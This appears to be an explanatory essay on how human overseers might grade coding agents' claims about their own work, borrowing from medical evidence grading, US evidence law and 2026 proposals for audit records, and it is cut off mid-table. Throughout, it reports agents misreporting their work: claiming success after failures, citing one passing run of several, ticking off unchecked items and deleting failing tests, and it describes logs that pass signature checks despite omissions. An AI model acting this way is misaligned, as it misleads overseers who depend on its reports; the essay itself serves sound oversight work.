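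Publication bias keeps some evidence from reviewers. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, journals never published 22 and presented 11 as positive. Someone who read only the journals would have found 48 positive trials and 3 others.

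An agent can create the same impression by running a test four times and reporting only the one pass. An overseer can normally count the other three runs in the transcript, whereas medical reviewers often have to guess whether studies are missing. They are told to be suspicious when all the studies are small and industry paid for most of them, even if they can't name a missing one. An overseer also has to guess if somebody sets several agents to work on the same task and passes on only the most encouraging report, because the overseer never receives the transcripts that contain the failures.

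### One event, which can often be repeated

GRADE applies to bodies of evidence, usually about the average effect of a treatment on many people, whereas an agent's claim is about one program or one thing it did on one occasion. This difference affects the starting level most. Randomisation matters in medicine because it helps show what would have happened without the treatment, which is irrelevant to a claim like "I ran the tests". GRADE itself makes an exception when no comparison is needed. Perforation of the bowel hardly ever occurs by itself in a given month, so a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy could establish the rate, 0.85 per 1,000, without a control group.

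Claims about causes and repairs need a comparison, and software has an advantage over medicine here. An overseer can often run a program with the agent's edit, remove the edit and run it again, whereas a doctor can't treat a patient and also see how the same patient would have done untreated. If the program crashed at every start before the edit and never crashes after it, the evidence resembles that for adrenaline in anaphylactic shock. Guyatt and colleagues note that patients did so badly without adrenaline and so much better with it that nobody thought a formal study worthwhile.

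If a check takes a minute to repeat, the overseer should run it rather than debate how good the agent's version was. Grading is worthwhile when repetition is slow, expensive or impossible, which is fairly common. Yang and colleagues could not restore the original working environments from their transcripts, and nobody can safely repeat a payment or the deletion of a customer's files to see whether the agent described it correctly.

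The rule on inconsistency also needs correcting. Core GRADE users never lower a rating for inconsistency when there is only one study, because it has nothing to disagree with. Applied unchanged to agents, this rule would favour an agent that ran a test once over one that ran it five times and reported a failure. Medical reviewers can still lower a single study's rating for other reasons. In its answers to users' questions, Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* allows them to lower it by up to three levels for imprecision if the study is small enough, and to suspect unpublished failures even when only one study exists. An overseer would likewise have to consider whether a single run is too little evidence and whether the agent left out failed runs.

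### Do the grades predict what holds up?

Grades are useful only if claims with better grades are right more often. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested this for a version of GRADE used by US government-funded review centres. As their reference, they used results that reviewers for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, had graded high. Pairs of researchers, who agreed only moderately with each other, then graded 160 bodies of evidence, and the team counted how many of the estimates stayed stable as new studies came in.

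In an earlier survey, 208 experts expected at least 86% of high-graded estimates to remain stable, but only 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. They expected no more than 33% of the lowest-graded estimates to remain stable, but 54% did under the strictest definition. Only the moderate-graded estimates matched expectations under all three definitions.

Gartlehner and colleagues also measured discrimination, or how well the grades separate estimates that last from those that change. They used the C index, which is the probability that a randomly chosen estimate that lasts has a better grade than a randomly chosen one that changes, with ties counting as half. GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.5 for chance. The mismatch with experts' expectations is easier to repair. In an analysis after the fact, the researchers used the most favourable values within the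 ranges the experts had given, and the grades fitted acceptably on two of the three definitions. This changes what people should expect from a grade but doesn't make the grades any better at telling estimates apart.

The test may have made GRADE's low grades look too pessimistic. Gartlehner and colleagues used only questions on which the evidence eventually earned a high grade, and early estimates on such questions may have been unusually likely to remain stable.

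A later study found a better result for the top grade. *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, 2024) compared 150 Cochrane reviews with updates that included new data. Of 29 high-certainty results, 27 kept the same direction and level of statistical significance. Stability did not fall steadily across the lower grades. 75.6% of moderate results stayed the same, compared with 64.6% of low ones and 75.0% of very low ones. The number of limitations predicted stability better than the grade did. Results with no limitations stayed the same in 93.2% of cases, compared with 74.5% for those with one limitation, 68.2% for two and 61.5% for three.

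Both studies measured stability, which is an imperfect proxy for truth. An update usually includes the old data, so its result partly depends on the earlier one, and a result too imprecise to be significant may stay that way for years and count as stable. The second study still matters for grading agents' claims, because it found a large gap between "no known problem" and "at least one", while the finer distinctions among results with problems were doubtful. The evidence about an agent's claim may not support four levels, and anyone who wants four should first check that they predict different error rates.

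### Criticisms of GRADE

One complaint about GRADE is that it is hard to use, and its developers largely agree. In *Why Core GRADE is needed*, Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that 20 years of papers had left the guidance poorly organised and partly out of date. Their response, Core GRADE, simplifies some judgments considerably. For example, reviewers rate each study's risk of bias as either low or high.

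Even with simpler labels, reviewers must decide how many bad items make a study high-risk. Guyatt and colleagues mention three reviews that set the threshold at one, two and three respectively. They would accept one or two, find any more questionable, and ask reviewers to state and defend their threshold. Specialists also disagree about which tools to use. Guyatt and colleagues suggest the Newcastle-Ottawa scale for non-randomised studies because it is simple, while Kolaski and colleagues complain that reviewers justify using it by citing a paper that found it unreliable and advised against it.

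A more serious worry is that a formal grade makes weak work look respectable. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a reader's letter in The BMJ, objects that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed clinical studies. Core GRADE's rules guard against this. Reviewers should normally lower the rating if studies at high risk of bias dominate the evidence, and they should publish their reasons beside the rating so that others can object. But the rules work only if people follow them, and Kolaski and colleagues cite a sample of clinical guidelines from 2017 and 2018 in which more than half had not applied even basic systematic methods to their evidence. A grade on an agent's claim would also need its reasons attached, along with the records they refer to, because readers would otherwise have to take the grade on trust.

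The argument over thresholds turns partly on how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, a question Guyatt and colleagues think medical researchers will probably never be able to answer. For agents, someone could answer it by taking a few hundred claims that rest on the agent's own tests, running independent tests on the same versions of the code, and counting how often the agent's tests had given the wrong answer.

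## What does the law of evidence say about self-interested testimony and records?

Medical reviewers normally assume that researchers did roughly what their papers describe, and none of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating covers a trial that never took place. Courts can't assume that witnesses are telling the truth, and witnesses are often parties to the case with something to gain from the verdict.

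Until the mid-nineteenth century, English courts barred the parties to a civil case, and anyone else with money at stake in it, from testifying. Parliament abolished these bans in 1843 and 1851, and a stake in the outcome became a reason to give testimony less weight rather than exclude it. An overseer should probably also consider an agent's report on its own work but give it less weight. The agent has no money at stake, but it is describing its own performance, and its training may have rewarded reports that people liked.

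How much a statement should count depends on how often the speaker would make it if it were false. When the customer-service agents in Advani's study failed, they claimed success 35.6% of the time. If they always claimed success when they succeeded, a claim of success would be 2.8 times as likely after a success as after a failure (the likelihood ratio). The agents succeeded in 82% of runs, so a claim would raise the probability of success from 82% to 93%. For the worst model, which claimed success in 79% of its failures, the ratio would be below 1.3, and a claim would be almost no evidence of success.

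### Credibility, piece by piece

David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, divided a witness's credibility into three attributes in *The Evidential Foundations of Probabilistic Reasoning* (1994). He used a different set of attributes for tangible evidence, such as documents and instrument readings. Both sets apply when an agent reports that the tests pass and a log supports the report.

| Attribute | General question | Question about the agent's work |
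|---|---|---|
| Veracity (witness) | Does the witness believe the statement? | Did the agent report a pass after seeing a failure? |
| Objectivity (witness) | Does the belief rest on what the witness observed, or on hopes and expectations? | Did the agent read the result, or assume it because the edit looked right? |
| Observational sensitivity (witness) | How well could the witness observe? | Did the agent see the full output or one filtered line? |
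| Authenticity (record) | Is the item what its presenter claims? | Did the test program write this log, for this version of the code? |
| Accuracy (record) | Does the instrument distinguish the states that matter? | Would the test have failed if the bug were still there? |
| Reliability (record) | Would the instrument give the same reading again? | Does the test give the same result on every run? |

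Evidence can have one of these attributes and lack another. A test that passes whatever the code does is perfectly reliable, but its result gives the overseer no information. A witness can also be honest but mistaken. This may have been true of the agent that promised the database tables would exist, since it seems to have inferred the result from what its routine was supposed to do.

Schum also separated credibility from competence, which is whether the witness had access to the event and understood it. The agent that listed a menu link as "Verified working" without seeing the page lacked that access. An overseer who checks competence first can dismiss such a claim without judging the agent's honesty.

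### Secondhand statements and routine records

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that what was said is true. American courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions. The speaker may have lied, misspoken, misremembered or misperceived, and lawyers can't expose this by cross-examining someone who isn't there.

Agents also pass on secondhand statements. In the case of the silent audio program, the main agent reported a subagent's guess as fact. US courts require a separate justification for each statement when one out-of-court statement contains another. An overseer can similarly trace a relayed claim back to the agent that made the original observation and grade that observation.

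Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception to the hearsay rule for business records. The record must be made at about the time of the event, either by someone with knowledge of it or from information such a person supplied. Both the activity and the record-keeping must be routine, and the other side can still object that the source or the method of preparation is untrustworthy. Businesses depend on accurate payrolls and shipping documents, and the clerks who fill them in seldom have a stake in a later lawsuit.

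The Supreme Court limited the exception in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). Two days after a collision at a railway crossing, the train's engineer gave a statement to a railway official and a representative of the state. He died before the trial, and the railway offered the statement as a record made in the regular course of its business. The Court refused to admit it because such reports were mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading". If such reports were admitted, a company could put its own version of any accident before a jury by routinely recording it.

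An agent's work report resembles the engineer's statement because, although agents routinely write one when they stop, they write it to tell the overseer how the work went. An automated build system's log is closer to a payroll, because the system tests every commit, whoever made it, and programmers rely on the results daily. The output of a command the agent chose to run falls between the two, since other software produced the text but the agent decided what to run and how much of the output to keep.

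A to-do list that an agent ticks off as it works is routine and made at the time, but the business-records exception also requires that the information come from someone with knowledge of it. The agents in Khan and K S's sessions often ticked off items without checking their edits.

Courts are more willing to consider statements that hurt the speaker, partly because people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. By that reasoning, an agent's admission that it skipped the last 40 files deserves more trust than a claim that it read everything. The reasoning is weaker after a user complains, because the agent may then concede just to be agreeable.

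### Is the record genuine?

A party that offers a record must first authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can do this for the output of a process or system by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) says that authenticating AI evidence involves confirming where the data came from, that the algorithm is intact and that the analysis was continuous. For a test log, an overseer would want to know which commit was tested, which version of the tests was run, and who could have changed the log before it arrived.

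A genuine record can still be wrong. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses an objection that the rule's wording confuses authentication with reliability. In the US federal courts, authentication is a much easier test to pass than reliability, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Jesse Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the rules.

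The committee also has a working draft of a rule on deepfakes, or fabrications made with AI. A party that calls an item a deepfake would first have to present evidence that could support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. An overseer could use the same two steps for logs that the agent could not alter, and investigate only if something specific looks wrong, such as a timestamp earlier than the edit the log is meant to cover. If the agent could have rewritten the log, the overseer already has a reason to ask for more evidence.

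### Experts and machines as witnesses

Ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they perceived. Experts may offer opinions, which courts test further. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court gave judges factors to consider. Singh and Devi list these as whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that govern its use, and its acceptance among scientists in the field.

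An agent's statement that "the crash came from X" is an opinion of this kind. A diagnosis the agent made ten minutes ago has no obvious equivalent of peer review, but an overseer can ask how the agent tested it and how often the same method has been wrong before.

Machine output is harder to classify under the law of evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that some of it is like human testimony because its value depends on the credibility of its source. When a machine prints a driver's blood alcohol level, for example, the jury has to trust the machine's analysis. Roth calls the possible causes of error "black box dangers". A machine's output may be false by design, unclear, or based on unsound analysis. The safeguards she considers include letting the opposing party examine and test the machine before trial,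 allowing that party to present the machine's earlier inconsistent results, and sometimes requiring corroboration.

Cross-examination can't expose these faults. Roth argues in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that the same problem affects statements by people who never appear in court. She also warns in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that such tools may seem more reliable than they are because they appear objective. A green tick beside a test result may well have that effect on a busy overseer.

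Unlike a breath-testing machine, a coding agent can answer questions, but its answers come from the same self-interested source as its original claims. An overseer therefore learns more by asking for the command and its full output than by asking whether the agent is sure.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert witness relies on AI. It does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert, for example through a technician who pressed a button and doesn't know how the system works. The hearsay rule doesn't apply either, because it covers statements by people. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University points out, in an article abstract given in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI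 and then use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit.

The Advisory Committee's proposed Rule 707 would hold AI output offered without an expert to the standards of Rule 702. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Most commenters thought the draft's term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. The redraft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, and would accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

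Under a note to the redraft, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent bodies have evaluated it, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Nearly all of this would help an overseer judge an agent's test results. If nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, judges following the note would usually reject the output, but a party could overcome the objection with studies showing a low error rate. An overseer can't see inside an agent either, and could reasonably accept such studies in place of an explanation.

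Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided to study its redraft further rather than publish it again, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says any version is more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. People disagree about whether courts need the rule. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association calls it redundant because the expert rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee scheduled a symposium on the question for October 2026.

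### Missing records

In the English case of *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith to learn its value. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and kept them. Since the goldsmith did not produce the stones in court, the judge told the jury to assume they were the finest that would fit the setting.

An adverse inference is the conclusion that a missing record would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. It rests on the idea that people who hold a helpful record will normally produce it, which doesn't apply if the record disappeared by accident. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure therefore allows a court to tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them.

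It is hard to show that an agent meant to hide something, so a missing log will usually leave its claim undecided. An overseer can be stricter if the agent was told to keep the complete output and kept only the encouraging part. Even then, the missing output is a reason to give the agent no credit for the check, but it does not prove that the tests failed.

Ontario is considering a similar approach to prompts, the instructions that people give an AI. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules under which a party could decline to disclose its prompts, but the judge could then refuse to admit the AI's output. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee behind the rules, gives the example of asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. The two requests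 would produce materially different answers. Likewise, a subagent told to confirm that a fix works may give a more favorable answer than one told to look for ways it still fails, so an overseer needs to see the instruction as well as the answer.

### From the log to the fix

John Henry Wigmore, an American legal scholar, proposed in 1913 that lawyers draw their arguments as charts. Each item of evidence and each conclusion gets its own mark, and arrows show which supports which. His charts could run to dozens of items, but a small one, read from the bottom up, is enough for a bug fix.

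```
5. The bug is fixed for the user
      ↑  Doubt: the user's conditions differ from the test's
4. The program no longer fails in the case tested
      ↑  Doubt: the test would pass even with the bug present
3. The delivered version passed the test
      ↑  Doubt: the log covers an earlier version
2. The test ran and passed
      ↑  Doubt: someone forged, edited or trimmed the log
1. The log shows "passed"
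```

Several of Yang and colleagues' cases each failed at one particular step. The "deployed and healthy" claim failed between 2 and 3, and the claim about the plugin tested with a mock client failed between 4 and 5.

The chart also helps an overseer decide where to focus effort. Suppose that three of the four steps are each 95% likely to hold, given the ones below them, but the step from 3 to 4 is only 60% likely because nobody knows whether the test can detect the bug. The whole chain then has a 51% chance of holding. Making the log impossible to forge would raise this to only 54%. Showing that the same test failed before the edit might raise the doubtful step to 95%, and the chain to 81%. The bug might still be fixed even if a step fails, so these figures measure how far this evidence supports the conclusion, not the overall chance that the program works.

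A second piece of evidence adds most when it could have differed from the first if the first was wrong. Two independent signs of success, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.8, have a combined ratio of almost 8. If the second only repeats the first, the ratio stays at 2.8. Courts are wary of repetition for this reason, and generally don't let a party support a witness by showing that the witness told the same story before, unless the other side has attacked the witness in certain ways. An agent's report, commit message and summary of changes likewise count as one piece of evidence, because they all come from the same agent.

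Most corroboration is only partly independent. If a second agent reruns the first agent's test on a clean machine, the overseer can be more confident that the test ran and passed, but a test that can't detect the bug will pass again. A second agent built on the same model may also misread the user's request in the same way. Having the user try to reproduce the original failure is better, because it doesn't rely on the log or the test.

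### What a record has to contain

The result of the health check behind the "deployed and healthy" claim included the commit it had examined, which exposed the mistake. Without that detail, the log would have been just as genuine, but nobody could have used it to find the mistake. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, turns this into a general test, which he calls evidentiary adequacy.

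A record is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about specific events if some procedure, using only the record, gives the true answer in every case the question covers. Janssen argues that a record can answer a question of the form "Did an event of category *C* stand in relation *R* to another event?" only if it contains both the category, which he calls typing, and the relation.

His main example is a firm in which one agent can read confidential papers about a deal and another can send messages to the trading desk. The firm permits both actions, and an ordinary log would show each as permitted, but not whether information from the papers ended up in a message. To show that, the log would have to mark the papers as confidential and the desk as off limits, and trace the message back to what the first agent had read.

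For the claim "the required tests passed on the delivered code", the typing identifies which log entries are the required tests, and the relation ties them to the delivered commit. Without the typing, the overseer knows only that some command succeeded on the delivered commit, and without the relation, only that the required tests passed on some version. Making the log tamper-evident, so that any later alteration would show, provides neither the typing nor the relation. Janssen predicts that recording more events without them will add less and less.

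He presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, since a record can have both features and still be incomplete or false. The criterion also covers only findings about particular events, so it could apply to "the program started on the user's machine at noon" but not to "the program is robust".

Janssen acknowledges that the criterion may be trivial if the records that firms keep already have both features. It follows almost directly from his definition of an answer, by much the same logic as Zhao and colleagues' proof that some claims must stay undecided. It is probably most useful as a checklist for designing logs before the work starts. Janssen has planned but not yet run an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one from a plain log, one from a log with relations added, and one from a record with both features. He would count the criterion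 as false or trivial if the first panel answered questions about relations as well as the third. He gives the criterion a B, for "well-supported", on his own five-level scale, but this grade is also testimony from an interested party.

### Where the analogy fails

Many rules of evidence keep material from jurors who might give it too much weight. An overseer decides alone and can discount a doubtful statement after reading it, so has little reason to exclude an agent's report outright. But an overseer may also give evidence too much weight. Some of the experienced developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code.

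Other rules protect people's rights. The Sixth Amendment gives defendants in US criminal cases the right to confront the witnesses against them, and Singh and Devi doubt that a defendant can exercise it against a machine-learning model. An overseer deciding whether to accept a bug fix doesn't need this protection, because nobody's liberty is at stake. Courts also restrict the use of past misconduct to show that someone did the same thing again, because it can be unfair to the accused. An overseer has no such duty to an agent and should use the agent's record of false claims.

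Courts also rely on opposing lawyers to look for weaknesses in each other's evidence, and the draft deepfake rule applies only if somebody raises a challenge. When an agent submits a report, nobody has that job unless the overseer assigns it to a person or another agent.

The largest difference is that courts mostly have to decide on the evidence the parties bring, while an overseer can usually order a fresh test. A fresh test settles many claims about outcomes, such as whether a program now starts, but it is less useful for claims about what the agent did. Running the tests today, for example, does not show that the agent ran them yesterday. For such claims an overseer depends on records, as a court does, and has to arrange for the right ones to be kept before the agent begins.

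## What would a grade for "the tests pass" or "the bug is fixed" look like?

Nobody appears to have published a standard for grading an agent's claims about its own work, but in 2026 several groups published ways to grade related things, such as the safeguards in a released agent or a claimed attack on a piece of software. An overseer can borrow from these methods, all of which work better on precise claims than on vague ones.

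### Fixing the claim first

Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if the parties have fixed its terms, records and decision rule in advance and the auditor can obtain the records. In their example, a firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 was covered by a permission that named the recipient and the exact file, and that a signed-in person had approved beforehand. This version is weaker than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets someone approve a batch at once, but an auditor can check it.

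The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every outside email must pass through each keep a log relevant to the claim. Zhao and colleagues assess the claim under five states of the evidence. In the first, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step. The claim stays undecided because a configuration doesn't record emails. A test file in a software project has the same weakness, since it doesn't show whether anyone ran the test.

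In the second state, the three logs match for one email, including a digital fingerprint of the attachment. That email complied, but the claim covers all the emails. In the third state, an email has no recorded approval, which contradicts the claim. A user had confirmed it in the chat window, but only a permission from the server counts. In the fourth state, the approval log is lost, so we can't tell whether another email complied.

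An agent's claims need the same rewriting. "The bug is fixed" doesn't specify which inputs the user cares about or what the program should do instead of failing, and more evidence won't help until it does. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated company, a grader who can't reach a verdict therefore has to say why. Either the run contains too little evidence and another record is needed, or the claim is too vague or contradicts itself and needs to be rewritten.

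Sometimes the best way to fix a poorly supported claim is to narrow it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide that grades the evidence for its own advice, grades individual claims of limited scope rather than whole sources. When no single study fully supports a recommendation, one of the guide's remedies is to narrow it to the part that someone has measured. The claim about the plugin that an agent had tested only with a mock client could be narrowed in the same way, to what the agent tested.

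### What the agent's own log can't show

In Zhao and colleagues' fifth state, the agent's log has a signature and a hash chain. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain unless someone recomputes everything after it. The log passes both checks but lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway lists four.

The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it does not log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The discrepancy is known only because of the gateway, and it stays unresolved until another record shows who sent the email.

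Zhao and colleagues prove that no signature can solve this, by the same argument that makes the "undecided" verdict necessary. If the agent leaves a forbidden email out of its log, the log and its signatures look exactly as they would if nobody had sent it, so a rule that reads only that log and never errs can't return "supported". The proof generously assumes that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. It also applies to claims such as "I changed nothing else".

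The transcript usually comes from the harness, the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls. That makes it better evidence than the agent's summary, but it still comes from a single source. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. When they added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its own record as it ran, the chain still verified in all 28 runs, 14 with one of the model's replies dropped and 14 with an invented sentence added.

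Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one model. Such gaps were much rarer in other harnesses. Across all the harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

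Dai and colleagues found the gaps by keeping a second log, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two logs in both directions exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. They had set the rules for this comparison before those records existed. An overseer can check "the tests pass" more easily, because an automated build system that the agent can't control will produce a second record of the tests.

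### Three ladders of evidence

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) is a scheme for grading a released version of an agent. It rates 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, such as whether a run can continue without limit, and separately records how strong the evidence for each rating is. The right-hand column below is an analogy and not part of the scheme.

| Level | Where the evidence comes from | Rough counterpart for a work report |
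|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nobody could assess it | No usable record |
| E1 | Documentation | The agent's statement |
| E2 | Code or configuration | The edit itself |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | The agent's own test run |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | Tests that anyone can rerun |
| E5a | The assessor's own test environment | The overseer's run |
| E5b | Testing independent of developer and assessor | A third party's run |

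The ratings and evidence together place an agent on a scale from 0 to 7 stripes. Naik and colleagues applied the scale to 30 public agents using only code and documentation, which limited each agent to two stripes at most. Seventeen agents earned one stripe and one earned two. The other 12 had no settled level because the AI judges had not seen the files they needed. 27 of the 30 results stayed the same when judges looked at the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 did when the selection of evidence changed. The upper half of the scale is untested, and nobody has shown that agents with more stripes fail less often.

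*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) proposes a six-level PROOF Ladder for scientific analyses that use AI-written code. At Level 1, the code is under version control and thoroughly tested. Level 2 adds public data and a declaration of how the researchers used AI, Level 3 adds instructions for reproducing the results, and Level 4 adds the full history, including the prompts. At Level 5, a different AI agent has helped to rebuild the analysis, and the new results fall within limits published beforehand. At Level 6, independent researchers attest that they have done the same.

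The PROOF Ladder does not grade whether a result is correct. Barnes notes that even a Level 6 analysis could contain the same bug in every version. The ladder is a proposal that has not been trialed, and his accompanying software supports it only up to Level 3. An overseer could use the lower levels as a guide to record-keeping, but a perfectly reproducible bug fix could still not work.

The ladder closest to an agent's claim comes from computer security. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, examined programs, produced with the help of AI, that are supposed to show that an attacker can exploit a particular known flaw. Such a program attacks a vulnerable version of some software and then prints whether it succeeded. Chen graded the evidence by asking four things of each case:

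- Did the run produce any signal, such as a crash? (G1)
- Did the signal match the behaviour of the flaw in question? (G2)
- Did it disappear when the input was harmless? (G3a, the negative control)
- Did it disappear on a version in which the developers had repaired the flaw? (G3b, the patched-version comparison)

Chen's strict confirmation (E1) requires the last three together. E2 does not require the patched version, and E3 covers everything less complete.

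One case shows why testing against the patched version matters. A program written to trigger a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, crashed the vulnerable version in the expected way, but it also crashed the official patched version. Its code included the comment "simulate vulnerability" and called a function without a required argument, which can crash any version.

Chen ran all 102 cases in one published benchmark. The main set of 87 runs produced 34 signals, of which 23 matched the flaw. Chen obtained 30 verdicts on patched versions, and the signal was still present in 20. In 7 of 19 negative controls, harmless input triggered the signal. Only two cases passed every check. The programs' success messages were unreliable, since 11 of the 17 successes they reported also appeared on the patched version, and they did not report 4 of the 10 signals that disappeared there.

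In a pilot, Chen compared claimed with confirmed success on five cases. The benchmark recorded four successes and Chen confirmed one, a gap of 60 percentage points. Five cases that Chen did not choose at random can't establish a general rate, and Chen describes the results as exploratory. The figure of 20 out of 30 also needs some care because, for certain old packages, the source Chen used for the "patched" version did not contain the repair, so a signal there is weak evidence about the attack. Even so, the OpenSSL case shows that a run can look right and match the description without testing the claim.

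### Tying a record to its claim

The ladders rank evidence by its origin or by the checks it has passed, but ranking alone doesn't stop someone from citing strong evidence for the wrong claim. Three other proposals from 2026 concern what to write beside each piece of evidence.

In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how MewDesign, a commercial design product, manages its coding agents. Each evidence record lists the claim, the thing checked, its version, who or what checked it, the result and the time. An agent may close a piece of work only if every required claim has a passing record for the current version. MewDesign treats a passing local test, a successful build, an accepted request to deploy, a healthy service and a trial of what the user sees as evidence for different claims. The company learned to separate them when a deployment service accepted a request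 before the running program had changed.

The version field worked as intended in one recorded episode. A change had passed its tests and been approved when a review led to a new commit. The system cancelled the approval and the test evidence. Just under an hour later, a reviewing agent found that the required checks on the new commit still referred to an earlier state of the project, and it stopped. Pang and colleagues present this as a single observation. Their audit, carried out by the system's main designer, covers 50 records from one company over a few days and has no comparison group.

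A version number doesn't show which behaviour a test covered. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) addresses this with software that turns a transcript into a graph, where claims, edits, files and tests are joined by links such as "supports" and "checked by". In one of its two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, that finds a shortest path through a given series of stops. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how the library treats missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final message reported one passing run, but the graph showed that the first run had covered the order of the stops and the later test had covered missing points.

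A person could use such a graph to see how far the evidence supports "it works." But an AI model draws many of the links and can get them wrong, so the software keeps the original records available. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether the software helps people review work better.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) also proposes that each record include its own limits. In this model, an evidence claim consists of an event, the property that the evidence supports, the mechanism behind it, the assumptions it needs, its limitation and the threats it is meant to address. For example, a signed approval supports the claim that someone recorded an approval, assuming the approver's digital key was valid. It does not establish that the approver had the authority to approve or that approving was wise. For a test log, the limitation might read "no test used an empty file".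 The model is conceptual and Brömme reports no evaluation of it, but adding the limitation line takes almost no effort.

He also proposes a simple measure of coverage:

*C* = *M* / *N*

Here *N* is the number of events that should have left a record and *M* is the number that did. He insists that *N* come from a source other than the records being examined, because missing records would otherwise be left out of both numbers. The same problem exists in software testing. Suppose a project has 240 tests and an agent deletes three that fail. The new log will show 237 passes out of 237, or 100%. Against a list made before the agent started, the result is 237 out of 240, or 98.75%, and the overseer knows to ask about the other three.

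### A worked example

The following example is an illustration. It is not an existing standard, and nobody has tested its levels.

A program adds up the orders in a spreadsheet file and crashes if the file is empty. The project's 240 tests all passed before the agent started work, because none of them uses an empty file. The agent makes some edits and reports: "All tests pass. The crash on empty input is fixed."

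The overseer starts by rewriting both claims. The first becomes "each of the 240 original tests, unaltered, passes on the commit that the agent delivered." The second has to specify what counts as an empty file, and the overseer settles on four cases: a file with nothing in it, a file with only column headings, a file with only blank lines, and no data from another program that feeds this one. In each case, the delivered version should report a total of zero and exit normally. Without that last condition, an agent could satisfy the claim by hiding the error message.

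The grade depends on three features of the evidence: its source (who produced it), its directness (whether it concerns the delivered version and the behaviour in question) and its coverage (how much of the claim it reaches). The first two adapt ideas from the law of evidence and from GRADE. The levels are:

- **High:** there is no known gap in source, directness or coverage.
- **Medium:** there is a gap, but the evidence would probably have looked different if the claim were false.
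- **Low:** the evidence would probably have looked much the same if the claim were false.

When a case is ambiguous, the overseer gives the lower grade, a rule that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also uses. If a check on the claim itself fails, the overseer gives the verdict "contradicted" instead of a low grade.

| Evidence as it arrives | "All tests pass" | "The crash on empty input is fixed" |
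|---|---|---|
| The agent's bare statement | Low | Low |
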